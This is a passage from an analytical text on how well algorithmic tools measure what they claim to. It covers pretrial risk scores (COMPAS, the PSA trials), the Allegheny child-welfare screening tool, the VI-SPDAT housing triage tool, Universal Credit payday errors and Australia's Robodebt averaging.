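The 2021 review of pretrial tools covered 11 studies that compared racial and ethnic groups. According to *Man and machine*, the review found that predictive validity was generally comparable across groups, but three of the studies reported lower validity for defendants of color. *Man and machine* cautions that error rates, which few validation studies report by group, might have led to a different assessment. It also notes that women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that treats them alike may overestimate women's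 risk.

None of these studies can show that the same score corresponds to the same rate of offending in both groups, because police may catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of Broward County defendants with their records over the next two years. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that, in ProPublica's analysis, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants without a new arrest had received a medium or high score. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48 percent of White defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had received a low score. Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because Black and White defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend.

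Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a disagreement about what fairness is. ProPublica wanted *error-rate balance*, where the tool makes each type of mistake equally often for both groups. Northpointe wanted *predictive parity*, where a high score implies the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. A tool generally can't satisfy both if the groups have different arrest rates.

Let p be the share of a group that has a new arrest, m the share of those people whom the tool misses, and v the share of high scorers who have a new arrest. In a group of N people, N × p × (1 − m) high scorers have a new arrest. For each of them, (1 − v)/v high scorers don't. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without a new arrest gives the share of them who wrongly got a high score:

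false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose that in two groups, 60 percent of the people a tool labels high risk have a new arrest, and the tool misses 40 percent of the people who have one. If half of the first group and 40 percent of the second have a new arrest, the false positive rates are 40 percent and about 27 percent. The tool satisfies predictive parity, but among people with no new arrest, those in the first group are much more likely to be labeled high risk.

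Both sides were roughly right about Broward County. In ProPublica's data, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants had a new arrest. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these figures imply that 62 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants with medium or high scores had a new arrest. Bringing the error rates closer together would mean using a different cutoff for each group or making the scores less accurate for one of them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a choice between values, and that putting it in mathematical terms hides that choice from the people it affects most.

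That seems right about the choice between the two definitions. But some of the problems with the evidence were factual, and choosing a definition of fairness would not have fixed them.

Both definitions count anyone without a new arrest as not having reoffended. If police missed more of the White offenders, some of the White defendants whose low scores ProPublica counted as correct had in fact reoffended, and the tool favored White defendants more than the figures show. If police missed more of the Black offenders, some of the Black defendants whose high scores were counted as wrong had in fact reoffended. Jacobs and Wallach criticize the use of arrests in the same paper. Their criticism applies to both sides of the dispute, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't resolve it.

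*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also applied a two-year cutoff only to people who hadn't reoffended. This kept too many people who had reoffended in the data and inflated the recidivism rates. Correcting the error should change the false positive and false negative rates little, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But predictive parity depends directly on the recidivism rates. If the true recidivism rates were 10 points lower in both groups, the share of high scorers with a new arrest would fall from 62 to 53 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 48 percent for White defendants. The gap between the groups would widen from about 3.4 to 4.6 points.

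Researchers have used the same data to test hundreds of ideas about fair algorithms, so faults in the data affect research well beyond this dispute. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and it relays advice against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes the objections of Bao and colleagues, who argue that, in addition to the problem with arrests, the records may misstate people's race, the predictors reflect racial disparities, and the data are not a representative sample. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these objections but still uses the data so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one.

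### What judges did with the scores

ProPublica's error rates describe scores. A defendant's freedom depends on a judge, who may ignore the score.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. If 40 percent of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, 37 percent lower odds would reduce that share to about 30 percent. But according to *Man and machine*, the reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Places that adopt a tool often change other policies at the same time, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

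The effects of these tools on judges also seem to fade. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a legal article, describes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences when a risk-assessment tool arrived but relied on it less over time. Strictly following the tool's advice would have sent fewer people to prison, but with slightly more reoffending. It would also have meant relatively longer sentences for young defendants, because risk scores treat youth as raising risk while judges often treat it as a reason for leniency.

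Judges can also respond differently from place to place. Before a Kentucky law on pretrial risk assessment, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to stay in jail before trial. After the law, the gap closed and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly.

#### The Dane County trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence, from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. For defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, officials allowed release without payment in 45 percent of cases with the PSA and 58 percent without it.

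These changes in bail made no detectable difference to new criminal activity, which occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the PSA and 75.5 percent with it. Judges required cash bail in about the same share of cases without the PSA (25.2 percent) as with it (25.6 percent), so the PSA mostly changed who had to pay. Judges with the PSA were no better at separating people who would get into trouble from those who wouldn't. If the court had always followed the recommendations, it would have required cash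 bail in more than a third of cases and made more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime.

Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" is a little too strong. With about 950 cases in each group, as in the interim data, the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 4 percentage points.

They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate it would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even a very accurate score could hardly have helped. The PSA changed roughly 6 decisions in 100, and if 5 percent of those involved someone whom bail could influence, it could have changed the behavior of only about 3 defendants in 1,000, too few for a trial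 of this size to detect.

#### Better algorithms, better judges

Some researchers see more potential in other algorithms. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model from past bail cases and simulated its decisions. *Man and machine* reports that the simulated decisions reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, and also reduced racial disparities. The judges in the data had released defendants with a 75 percent risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. But the simulation assumes that judges would follow the model, and the Wisconsin trial gives little reason to expect that.

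Overriding a tool isn't always a mistake. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges, so these findings are suggestive at best.

The evidence on racial disparities in decisions is also limited. A 2024 review of 21 studies found little sign that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but criticized the quality of the research. In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool's advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants, so at least some of the disparity there came from the judges. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites a Data Collaborative for Justice finding that New York City judges don't follow assessment recommendations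 and are not consistent across races.

#### The Utah trial

The most recent trial covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing, and the file included the PSA in a random half of cases. Imai and colleagues report that judges required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases without it and 46.1 percent with it. The share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18 percent without the PSA to 24 percent with it.

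The recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) were harsher than judges' decisions in Wisconsin but much more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. The PSA is scored the same way everywhere, but each place has its own judges and its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. A finding that the PSA makes courts more lenient or more severe in one county therefore can't be carried over to another.

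The recommendations did contain information about risk in Utah. Among defendants who had to pay cash bail in cases without the PSA, 14.0 percent of those whom the tool would have released were arrested again within two years, compared with 23.1 percent of the others. But Imai and colleagues argue that risk is only part of what a judge needs to know. Some people will stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides, and some will be arrested again either way. Bail prevents a new arrest only for a third group, and makes one more likely for a fourth. A risk score estimates what happens after release, so it can't identify the people for whom bail would prevent a new arrest.

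In the analysis, Utah judges' decisions with the PSA look better the more harmful cash bail is assumed to be compared with a new arrest. The published percentages imply that about 16.3 percent of defendants had a new arrest without the PSA and 17.1 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, then for every 100 defendants the PSA spared about five from cash bail and led to slightly less than one extra arrest. On those figures, a court should prefer the PSA if it considers requiring cash bail at least a sixth as harmful as a new arrest.

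## Child welfare and housing assessment

Child welfare hotline workers take calls about suspected abuse and neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The caller may know very little. An unnecessary investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family, and failing to investigate when necessary can leave a child in danger. Agencies use risk scores to make these decisions more consistent.

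### Caseworkers' forms

Many American agencies use Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of standard forms for the main decisions in a case. Its risk form is *actuarial*. The developers chose questions whose answers correlated with later maltreatment in past cases, and each answer adds a fixed number of points to the total. In a *consensus-based* form, experts choose the risk factors, and the worker rates each one and then makes an overall judgment.

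In 1999 Christopher Baird and colleagues had raters score the same case files on one actuarial form and two consensus-based ones. The raters agreed on the risk level much more often with the actuarial form. This is expected, because workers who give the same answers on an actuarial form always reach the same total, but workers who agree about every factor on a consensus-based form can still weigh the factors differently. Agreement was probably higher for both types than it would be if each worker had gathered the information separately. Baird also worked for the organization that developed Structured Decision Making (SDM).

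Workers can score a risk-assessment form consistently even if it doesn't measure risk accurately. If the form counts earlier investigations, two workers will usually agree on the number, but that number partly depends on how often teachers and neighbors have called the hotline.

### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help call workers with vague or incomplete reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes that version. Instead of a form, the tool uses the county's databases, which hold hundreds of items about the people named in a call. This is far more than a worker can weigh systematically, and the tool condenses the items into one number.

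The developers trained two models on calls from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and the other the chance that someone will call about the child again. Both use demographic data and records of past child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health for everyone connected with the call. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each point covering about 5 percent of children. The worker sees only the highest score from either model for any child on the call. If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

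Taking the highest score makes the result harder to interpret. A 16 could mean a fairly high chance of placement or a fairly high chance of another call, and another call shows only that someone was worried enough to make it. The result also depends on the number of children. About 15 percent of children have a placement score of 18 or more. If three children on a call each had an independent 15 percent chance of such a score, the chance that at least one had it would be 39 percent (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share most of their records, so the real increase must be smaller, but a large family is still more likely to get the label than a small one with similar records. That is reasonable if the county wants to know whether any child will enter foster care, but less so if it wants to know how dangerous the home is.

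### Removal from home as a proxy for harm

The hotline's main construct is harm to the child, which no database fully records. Removal is easier to count because the county knows about every case, and it can stand in for harm because the county usually removes a child only when it has serious concerns. However, a county that uses a tool to predict removal is predicting its own decisions.

Suppose two groups of families each have 1,000 children, 50 of whom are in real danger. Caseworkers remove 40 of the endangered children in each group. They also remove some children who were not in danger, 10 from the first group and 40 from the second.

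| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Endangered children removed | 40 | 40 |
| Other children removed | 10 | 40 |
| Removal rate | 5% | 8% |
| Removed children who were in danger | 80% | 50% |

A model that forecasts removals accurately will give the second group higher scores, even though children in that group are no more likely to be in danger. Hotline workers will then send more investigators to that group, and if caseworkers keep making removal decisions as they did before, the new removals will seem to confirm the scores.

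The developers' main reply is that high scores are linked to hospital visits for injuries, as described earlier. This link counts against the claim that the score reflects only the agency's habits, but it is a weaker reply to the problem in the table. In both groups, about 1 percent of the children who were not removed were in danger, and the rate among removed children was far higher. High scores would therefore be associated with more injuries overall, even though the proxy exaggerated the risk in one group. To detect that exaggeration, an evaluator would have to compare the injury rates of children from different groups who had the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' health.

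Pennsylvania's rules already require an investigation when a call concerns bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the score cannot affect whether workers investigate those calls. Workers use the score mainly on the remaining calls, many of which presumably concern neglect, where the injury evidence is weakest.

Critics also object to the inputs. A parent who gets drug treatment at a public clinic leaves a record that the model can use, while a parent who pays for private treatment does not. The model may therefore be measuring contact with public services, a concern Coston describes. Contact could still be informative if families who need more public help are also more often in crisis. The link between scores and injuries gives this some support, but poverty could produce the same link by increasing both contact with services and accidents at home. A stricter check would compare children whose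 families have similar benefit records but different scores. Evaluators could also test whether the scores predict a hospital outcome that maltreatment shouldn't affect, such as cancer treatment. If the scores predicted that as well as they predicted injuries, they would probably be reflecting poverty or hospital use.

### The period of wrong scores

For part of the tool's first year and a half, the county's software displayed some wrong scores because live database queries incorrectly returned 0 for certain counts and yes-or-no items, including some about a family's past child welfare cases. After the fault came to light, the county fixed it and made it public, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say organizations rarely do.

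They recalculated the scores from the stored records and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or close to right. Some of the remaining differences arose because the county's information changes as a case develops. For example, the county may learn that the abuser was not the person first named.

This was an unusual chance to see how people respond to an unreliable score, because deliberately showing call workers wrong scores would be unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker could decide whether to send the call for investigation. Workers sent about 45 percent of calls both before and after the launch, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for. The tool changed which calls they chose. Among calls whose recalculated score should have carried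 the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent.

But workers often departed from the displayed score when it was wrong:

- When the software displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose score was too low, and around 30 percent of the others.
- When a call should have had the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score the software displayed. This was true even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.
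- When the software displayed the mandatory label, workers investigated 66 percent of calls overall, but only 57 percent of those where the label was a mistake.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, a family with an inflated score was about as likely to be investigated as one with a correct score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's correct history in the county's system. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. Even so, the workers apparently corrected individual decisions without noticing the fault itself. The tool displayed only the final number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs too might have helped workers notice the false zeros, but might also have discouraged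 them from checking the original records.

The episode is strong evidence that these workers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that they recognized danger. "Too low" here means lower than the tool would have calculated from correct records, which include past child welfare cases. A worker who sent an investigator after reading about three earlier investigations was using the same information as the corrected score, so the worker's decision and that score would agree even if earlier investigations were a poor sign of danger.

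De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This supports the workers' choices, because the investigators had visited the families. But the investigators work for the same agency, and a family's history may well have influenced them too.

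The false zeros also resemble zeros that appear when the software works properly. A family that has used only private clinics has a 0 for public treatment, which is a correct count but a misleading sign of how the parents are doing. De-Arteaga and colleagues could find the faulty queries by running them again, but no recalculation would reveal the private treatment, and a call worker couldn't look it up either.

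### How workers treat ordinary scores

Workers in Allegheny County changed their decisions most for calls with very high or very low scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and certain risk factors and didn't account for context. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, though Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool.

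The caseworkers' complaint about past records is similar to the critics' objection, so the caseworkers' skepticism may protect some families from a weak measurement. But a more valid model would make little difference to families in the middle of the range if workers don't look at their scores.

The evidence on race in Allegheny County is modest but fairly reassuring about the workers. After the tool launched, the share of calls that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that, among calls that should have received the mandatory label, workers were quicker to override the tool for families in richer neighborhoods. Because these results concern how workers responded to the scores, they can't show whether the scores exaggerate the risk for some families.

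### The VI-SPDAT

Housing services use scores to decide who gets help first. In 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began to require regional homelessness programs to assess everyone in a standard way and put the people with the greatest needs first. More than a quarter of the roughly 400 programs reported using the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), according to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year project to test and revise the tool in Los Angeles. Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting created the VI-SPDAT by combining a survey for people living on the street, which covered medical risks and time spent homeless, with a longer assessment for deciding on services, according to their *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014).

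A worker reads the questions aloud and records the answers, and no one checks them against other records. The questions cover housing history, risks, daily functioning and health. The version for single adults in *Vulnerability Index* (2023) gives one point to anyone who has been homeless for at least six of the past 12 months, or who has had two or more episodes in three years that add up to at least 18 months. It gives another point to anyone who has never had a home in their own name or has ever been evicted. A person who has been homeless for six months and one who has been homeless for ten years get the same point for duration, so the score loses much of the information about something the tool is meant to capture.

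People with high total scores qualify for *permanent supportive housing*, a long-term home with services such as mental health care. People with middling scores qualify for *rapid rehousing*, short-term help with rent, and people with low scores are told to look for ordinary affordable housing. In Los Angeles the scale ran to 17 and a person needed 8 to get priority for supportive housing, so one point could decide whether someone got a home.

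### Scoring the same person again

The VI-SPDAT spread across the country before anyone independent had properly tested it. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown et al., 2018) examines the first version, using the records of 1,495 people whom a Midwestern county assessed between 2014 and 2016. Brown and colleagues summarize the results in Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018). Among people who took the survey twice, 89 percent got a different score the second time. Four items in which the worker rated how impaired the person seemed were also inconsistent, and the second version dropped them.

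The 89 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts even a one-point change, and a decent tool with this many possible totals would rarely give the same one twice. If nobody's circumstances had changed and the errors followed a normal distribution, each score would need a random error with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for 89 percent of pairs to differ. With a cutoff of 8, a person with a true score of 7 would then qualify in about 42 percent of assessments, and a person with a true score of 5 in about 16 percent.

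The real random error was probably smaller, since some people's lives had changed between the surveys. Agencies also don't choose people for a second survey at random. One provider told the Los Angeles researchers about preparing clients for reassessment when the agency wanted to help them raise their score. These clients' scores will change more than those of people whose first score seemed right. A fair estimate would need a random sample of people surveyed twice, a few weeks apart.

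A larger study used Utah's records from August 2014 to October 2022. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary of the study, reports that two assessments by the same worker agreed more closely than two by different workers. This was true of the VI-SPDAT, the longer SPDAT, and the family versions of both. Reliability fell as the time between assessments grew, with the largest drop between six months and a year.

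The researchers suggest, plausibly, that people speak more openly to a worker they know, but the same result could occur because a worker remembers the earlier answers or tends to score high or low. The drop after six months is a good reason to reassess people more than once a year, but it doesn't show how much of the tool's inconsistency is error, because people's circumstances also change.

The Utah study also found poor internal consistency for the short VI-SPDAT and good internal consistency for the full SPDAT. As explained earlier, internal consistency matters little for a short checklist of separate problems. The better agreement between raters on the full SPDAT is more persuasive. Only people who score high on the short version normally go on to the full one, and such a narrow group should lower the agreement statistics. The researchers attribute the difference to the more thorough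 training for the full SPDAT.

The main weakness of the short survey seems to be that it depends on what people disclose. Stern (2024), in *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing*, describes a client in Los Angeles who had taken the VI-SPDAT at least twice and had a score of 6 out of 17. In late 2021, Debra Gatlin of the county's mental health department assessed him again. She reassured him that the questions weren't meant to get him into trouble, and he mentioned military service and other history that he had previously kept back. He scored 16 and soon had several housing options. His earlier assessments had all missed the same facts, so repeating the survey in the usual way had not corrected the error.

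### Whether the score identifies vulnerable people

Brown and colleagues also found that, among people who moved into permanent housing, the total score did not significantly predict who returned to homeless services. The type of housing was a better predictor. Some items gave unexpected results, and having a health condition was associated with lower vulnerability on the rest of the scale.

Returns to homeless services are a difficult test of the VI-SPDAT's validity because people with high scores are supposed to get the most support, and if the support works, they will return less often. A valid score could then have almost no relationship with returns. Petry, Hill and colleagues, in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns*, compared scores with returns in several American communities between 2015 and 2018. They caution that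 their administrative data don't allow a formal test of validity.

The Los Angeles researchers had better data because they could link the survey to the records of other county agencies. They used 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people from July 2015 to October 2018 and adjusted for the effects of housing some people had received. With an advisory board of service workers and homeless and formerly homeless people, they defined vulnerability as having at least one "adverse event" within two years. These events were an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis admission, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, and a death recorded by the coroner.

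The VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.54 for these events, barely better than guessing. Of the people in its top tenth, 49 percent had an adverse event. This is much stronger evidence against the tool than the study of returns, because the sample is far larger and the outcomes don't come from the housing system.

However, the outcome measure also has faults. It counts one emergency visit the same as a death. It includes only visits to the county's own hospitals, so a person who went to a private hospital or avoided doctors might seem to have had a good two years. Jail bookings depend on policing as well as on the person's behavior. These faults could somewhat lower the score of a tool that measured vulnerability well, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.54 and a useful score.

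For comparison, CESTTRR's researchers trained a flexible model on about 100 items from records, including people's past use of county health, benefit and justice services. It reached an AUC of 0.83. Some of that accuracy must come from real differences in health and circumstances. But the events it predicts come from the same agencies as many of its inputs, and people who used county hospitals before are likely to use them again. Like the Allegheny model, it would probably miss vulnerable people who have had little contact with public agencies.

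### Racial differences in the scores

In a 2020 survey of 45 service providers in Los Angeles, 13 percent thought the VI-SPDAT worked "very well" for White clients, 6 percent for Black clients and 4 percent for Latino clients. The data confirmed that the tool had a racial gap. The researchers measured it with the *generalized false negative rate*

GFNR = average of (1 − p) among people who had an adverse event

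where p is the probability of an adverse event that the tool's score implies. A high rate means that the tool gave low probabilities to people who turned out to be vulnerable. It was 54 percent for White clients, 5.9 points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients. Among people who went on to have an adverse event, then, the tool had given White clients an average chance of 46 percent and Black clients about 40 percent.

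The most likely reason for the gap is that people disclose different amounts. The survey asks about drug use, trauma, sex and arrests, often at a first meeting. Debra Jackson, who matches clients with housing, told Stern that Black clients in particular may fear how the authorities will use their answers. Part of the measured gap could also come from how the outcome is measured. If police arrest Black homeless people more readily for the same behavior, more of them will have an adverse event on record, including some whom the tool correctly rated as less vulnerable. The researchers could check this by recalculating the gap with jail and probation left out of the outcome.

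Data from Utah support the same conclusion using a different outcome. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, analyzed 57,767 records and found that people of color, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than White people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. Rehn used *differential item functioning*, which checks whether people with the same overall level of vulnerability answer a particular question differently depending on their group. The method is good at finding questions that work badly for one group, but it can miss a group that underreports its vulnerability equally on every question, because the group's total scores also fall and its members are matched with less vulnerable people.

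Lower scores could reflect lower need, so Rehn also compared how soon people returned to a shelter. Among those who got no housing help, people of color had one of the highest return rates, despite their lower scores. Shelter use is an imperfect sign of need, since some people sleep outside or stay with relatives instead. But the tool ranked these groups lower than their later shelter use would justify, and the Los Angeles data show a gap in the same direction for hospital, jail and death records.

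A wrong score has large consequences if the housing works as well as Rehn's figures suggest. The median time before returning to a shelter was 28 days for people without housing help, 841 days for people in rapid rehousing and 1,522 days for people in permanent supportive housing. Some of that difference probably comes from who gets housing and manages to move in, so the figures don't show the effect of housing alone.

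### The replacement in Los Angeles

The VI-SPDAT's developers stopped promoting it after criticism of its reliability and validity. Los Angeles now trains staff on the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, whose design comes from the CESTTRR project. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for sessions in April 2026, describes it as a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults.

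The researchers started with the old survey's answers and looked for the questions and weights that best predicted adverse events. A version that aimed only at accuracy had an AUC of 0.64. They then adjusted it until the gaps between racial groups nearly disappeared, which lowered the AUC to 0.60. The statistical analysis needed only nine questions. The advisory board and local officials thought nine was too few and asked for others that mattered to them. Adding these hardly changed the results. The table compares the two tools on the data the researchers had set aside for testing. The gaps between racial groups are differences in the generalized false negative rate.

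| | VI-SPDAT | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| AUC for an adverse event | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Adverse events in the top tenth | 49% | 57% |
| Gap for Black clients, compared with White clients | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap for Latino clients, compared with White clients | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

An AUC of 0.60 is still low, below nearly all the averages reported for criminal justice tools. The figures in the table also come from applying the new weights to answers to the old questions. The advisory board then rewrote most of those questions to make them clearer and less upsetting, and the project recommended that workers wait until they know the client, read the questions word for word at first, and find a private place to ask them. CESTTRR expects people to be more forthcoming as a result. If they are, their answers will relate differently to later events, and the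 weights based on the old answers may no longer be the best ones or keep the racial gaps small.

The project piloted the new wording with 18 case managers and 49 clients at nine agencies. Clients were comfortable with the questions, and the case managers preferred the new tool. But the researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so the pilot could not show whether two workers would get the same score or whether the new scores predict anything. CESTTRR recommends regular checks of the region's data once the tool is in use, which would show whether the scores are predictive. Testing reliability requires a separate study in which two trained workers assess the same clients a few weeks apart, and the man whose score went from 6 to 16 suggests that this study should come early.

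The new tool also keeps the old definition of who should come first. Reba Stevens, an advisory board member who had been homeless for 21 years, argued for helping people soon after they lose their homes, when a little support might be enough. She thought she would have scored much lower at 19 than at 40, and that help at 19 might have spared her most of the years of homelessness in between. The board sympathized but concluded that federal rules required it to put the most vulnerable people first. A score for the risk of adverse events doesn't measure who would gain most from a home. CESTTRR therefore advises against using the score as a cutoff for eligibility or the only basis for matching people with housing.

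Los Angeles has held back a second algorithm that would have matched clients with types of housing, and staff make those matches instead. A team in rural Missouri began a similar revision of its own assessment in 2023. CESTTRR recommends that other regions copy the method rather than the questionnaire, because the weights come from one county's hospitals, jails and shelters.

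## Benefit calculation and fraud detection

Benefit agencies can calculate a payment without human judgment. In Britain, employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and software works out each claimant's Universal Credit. Rerunning the calculation on the same records would give the same payment, which would suggest perfect reliability even if the payment were wrong.

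### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit divides a claim into one-month assessment periods, starting on the day the person first becomes entitled. Jacobs and Wallach repeat Human Rights Watch's example of a claimant who is paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April. If the assessment period runs from 30 March to 29 April, the software counts £2,000 as one month's income. If the next wage arrives on 30 May, the following period, which ends on 29 May, contains no wage.

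Shifting the start date reveals the fault. A period that starts on 29 March ends on 28 April and contains only the March wage. One that starts on 31 March contains only the April wage. Every start date except the 30th gives £1,000, although the job and the pay are the same. The developers would have needed to test every date, because testing two or three would probably have missed the one that fails.

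The software counts £1,000 too much income in one period and £1,000 too little in the next, so the errors in income cancel out, but the errors in the benefit don't. Under the 2020 rules, a parent who received help with housing costs could earn £292 in each period before the payment fell, and then lost 63 pence for each further pound.

| | Two normal periods | Both wages in one period |
|---|---|---|
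| Income counted | £1,000, then £1,000 | £2,000, then £0 |
| Reduction in benefit | £446, then £446 | £1,076, then £0 |
| Total reduction | £892 | £1,076 |

The claimant loses £184 because the second period's allowance goes unused and doesn't carry over.

Four working mothers took the department to court over this. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal describes how employers who normally pay on the last day of the month pay early when that day falls on a weekend or bank holiday. In 2018, a claimant with such a payday and an assessment period starting on the last day of the month would have lost the allowance four times. At that year's rate of £192, the claimant would have lost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Danielle Johnson, one of the four women, said she was losing. Another, Claire Woods, received £65 in benefit for a period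 with two wages, £914 for a period with one and £1,281 for a period with none. She gave up her intended career in the health service, which pays on the last working day, and took local jobs with paydays that avoided the problem.

The courts disagreed about what the regulations required the software to measure. The lower court thought it was the income that belonged to each period, so the department should have adjusted for wages paid early. The Court of Appeal decided it was the money received in the period. On that reading, the software measured the required quantity exactly, but that quantity was still a poor measure of a person's monthly earnings.

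The department defended the rule by saying that its automated system needed simple inputs, that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a claim by hand would take about an hour and a half. The Court of Appeal replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, and that software could recognize two roughly equal wages and move the second into the next period. It ruled that the department's failure to adjust for these paydays was irrational.

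*The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) came into force that November. According to DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the department can now move a monthly wage to another assessment period to keep a regular cycle. The problem affects less than 1 percent of working claimants, according to the memorandum. A fault that rare would hardly affect an average accuracy figure, which is another reason to test the rule with unusual dates as well as typical claims.

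The provision for regular cycles covers only monthly wages. People paid every four weeks have 13 paydays a year and 12 assessment periods, so at least one period must contain two wages. They usually have a wage in each of the remaining periods, so they are less likely to lose an allowance, but their benefit still falls sharply in one month.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used annual tax records to look for past overpayments of benefits. Legal entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period. When a recipient didn't explain a difference between the tax records and the benefit records, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

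Suppose a person earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Their earnings total A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Error | −A$500 | +A$500 |

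The average error over the year is zero, but the calculation overstates income by A$500 in every fortnight when the person was claiming the benefit. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though the person had reported everything correctly. The errors in the other 13 fortnights can't offset this because the person was not claiming then.

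Rerunning Robodebt's calculation would give A$2,600 every time. The average would also stay the same if the person's work moved to different fortnights within the year, although the true entitlement could change completely. Universal Credit had the opposite fault, because measured income varied with a date that should not have mattered.

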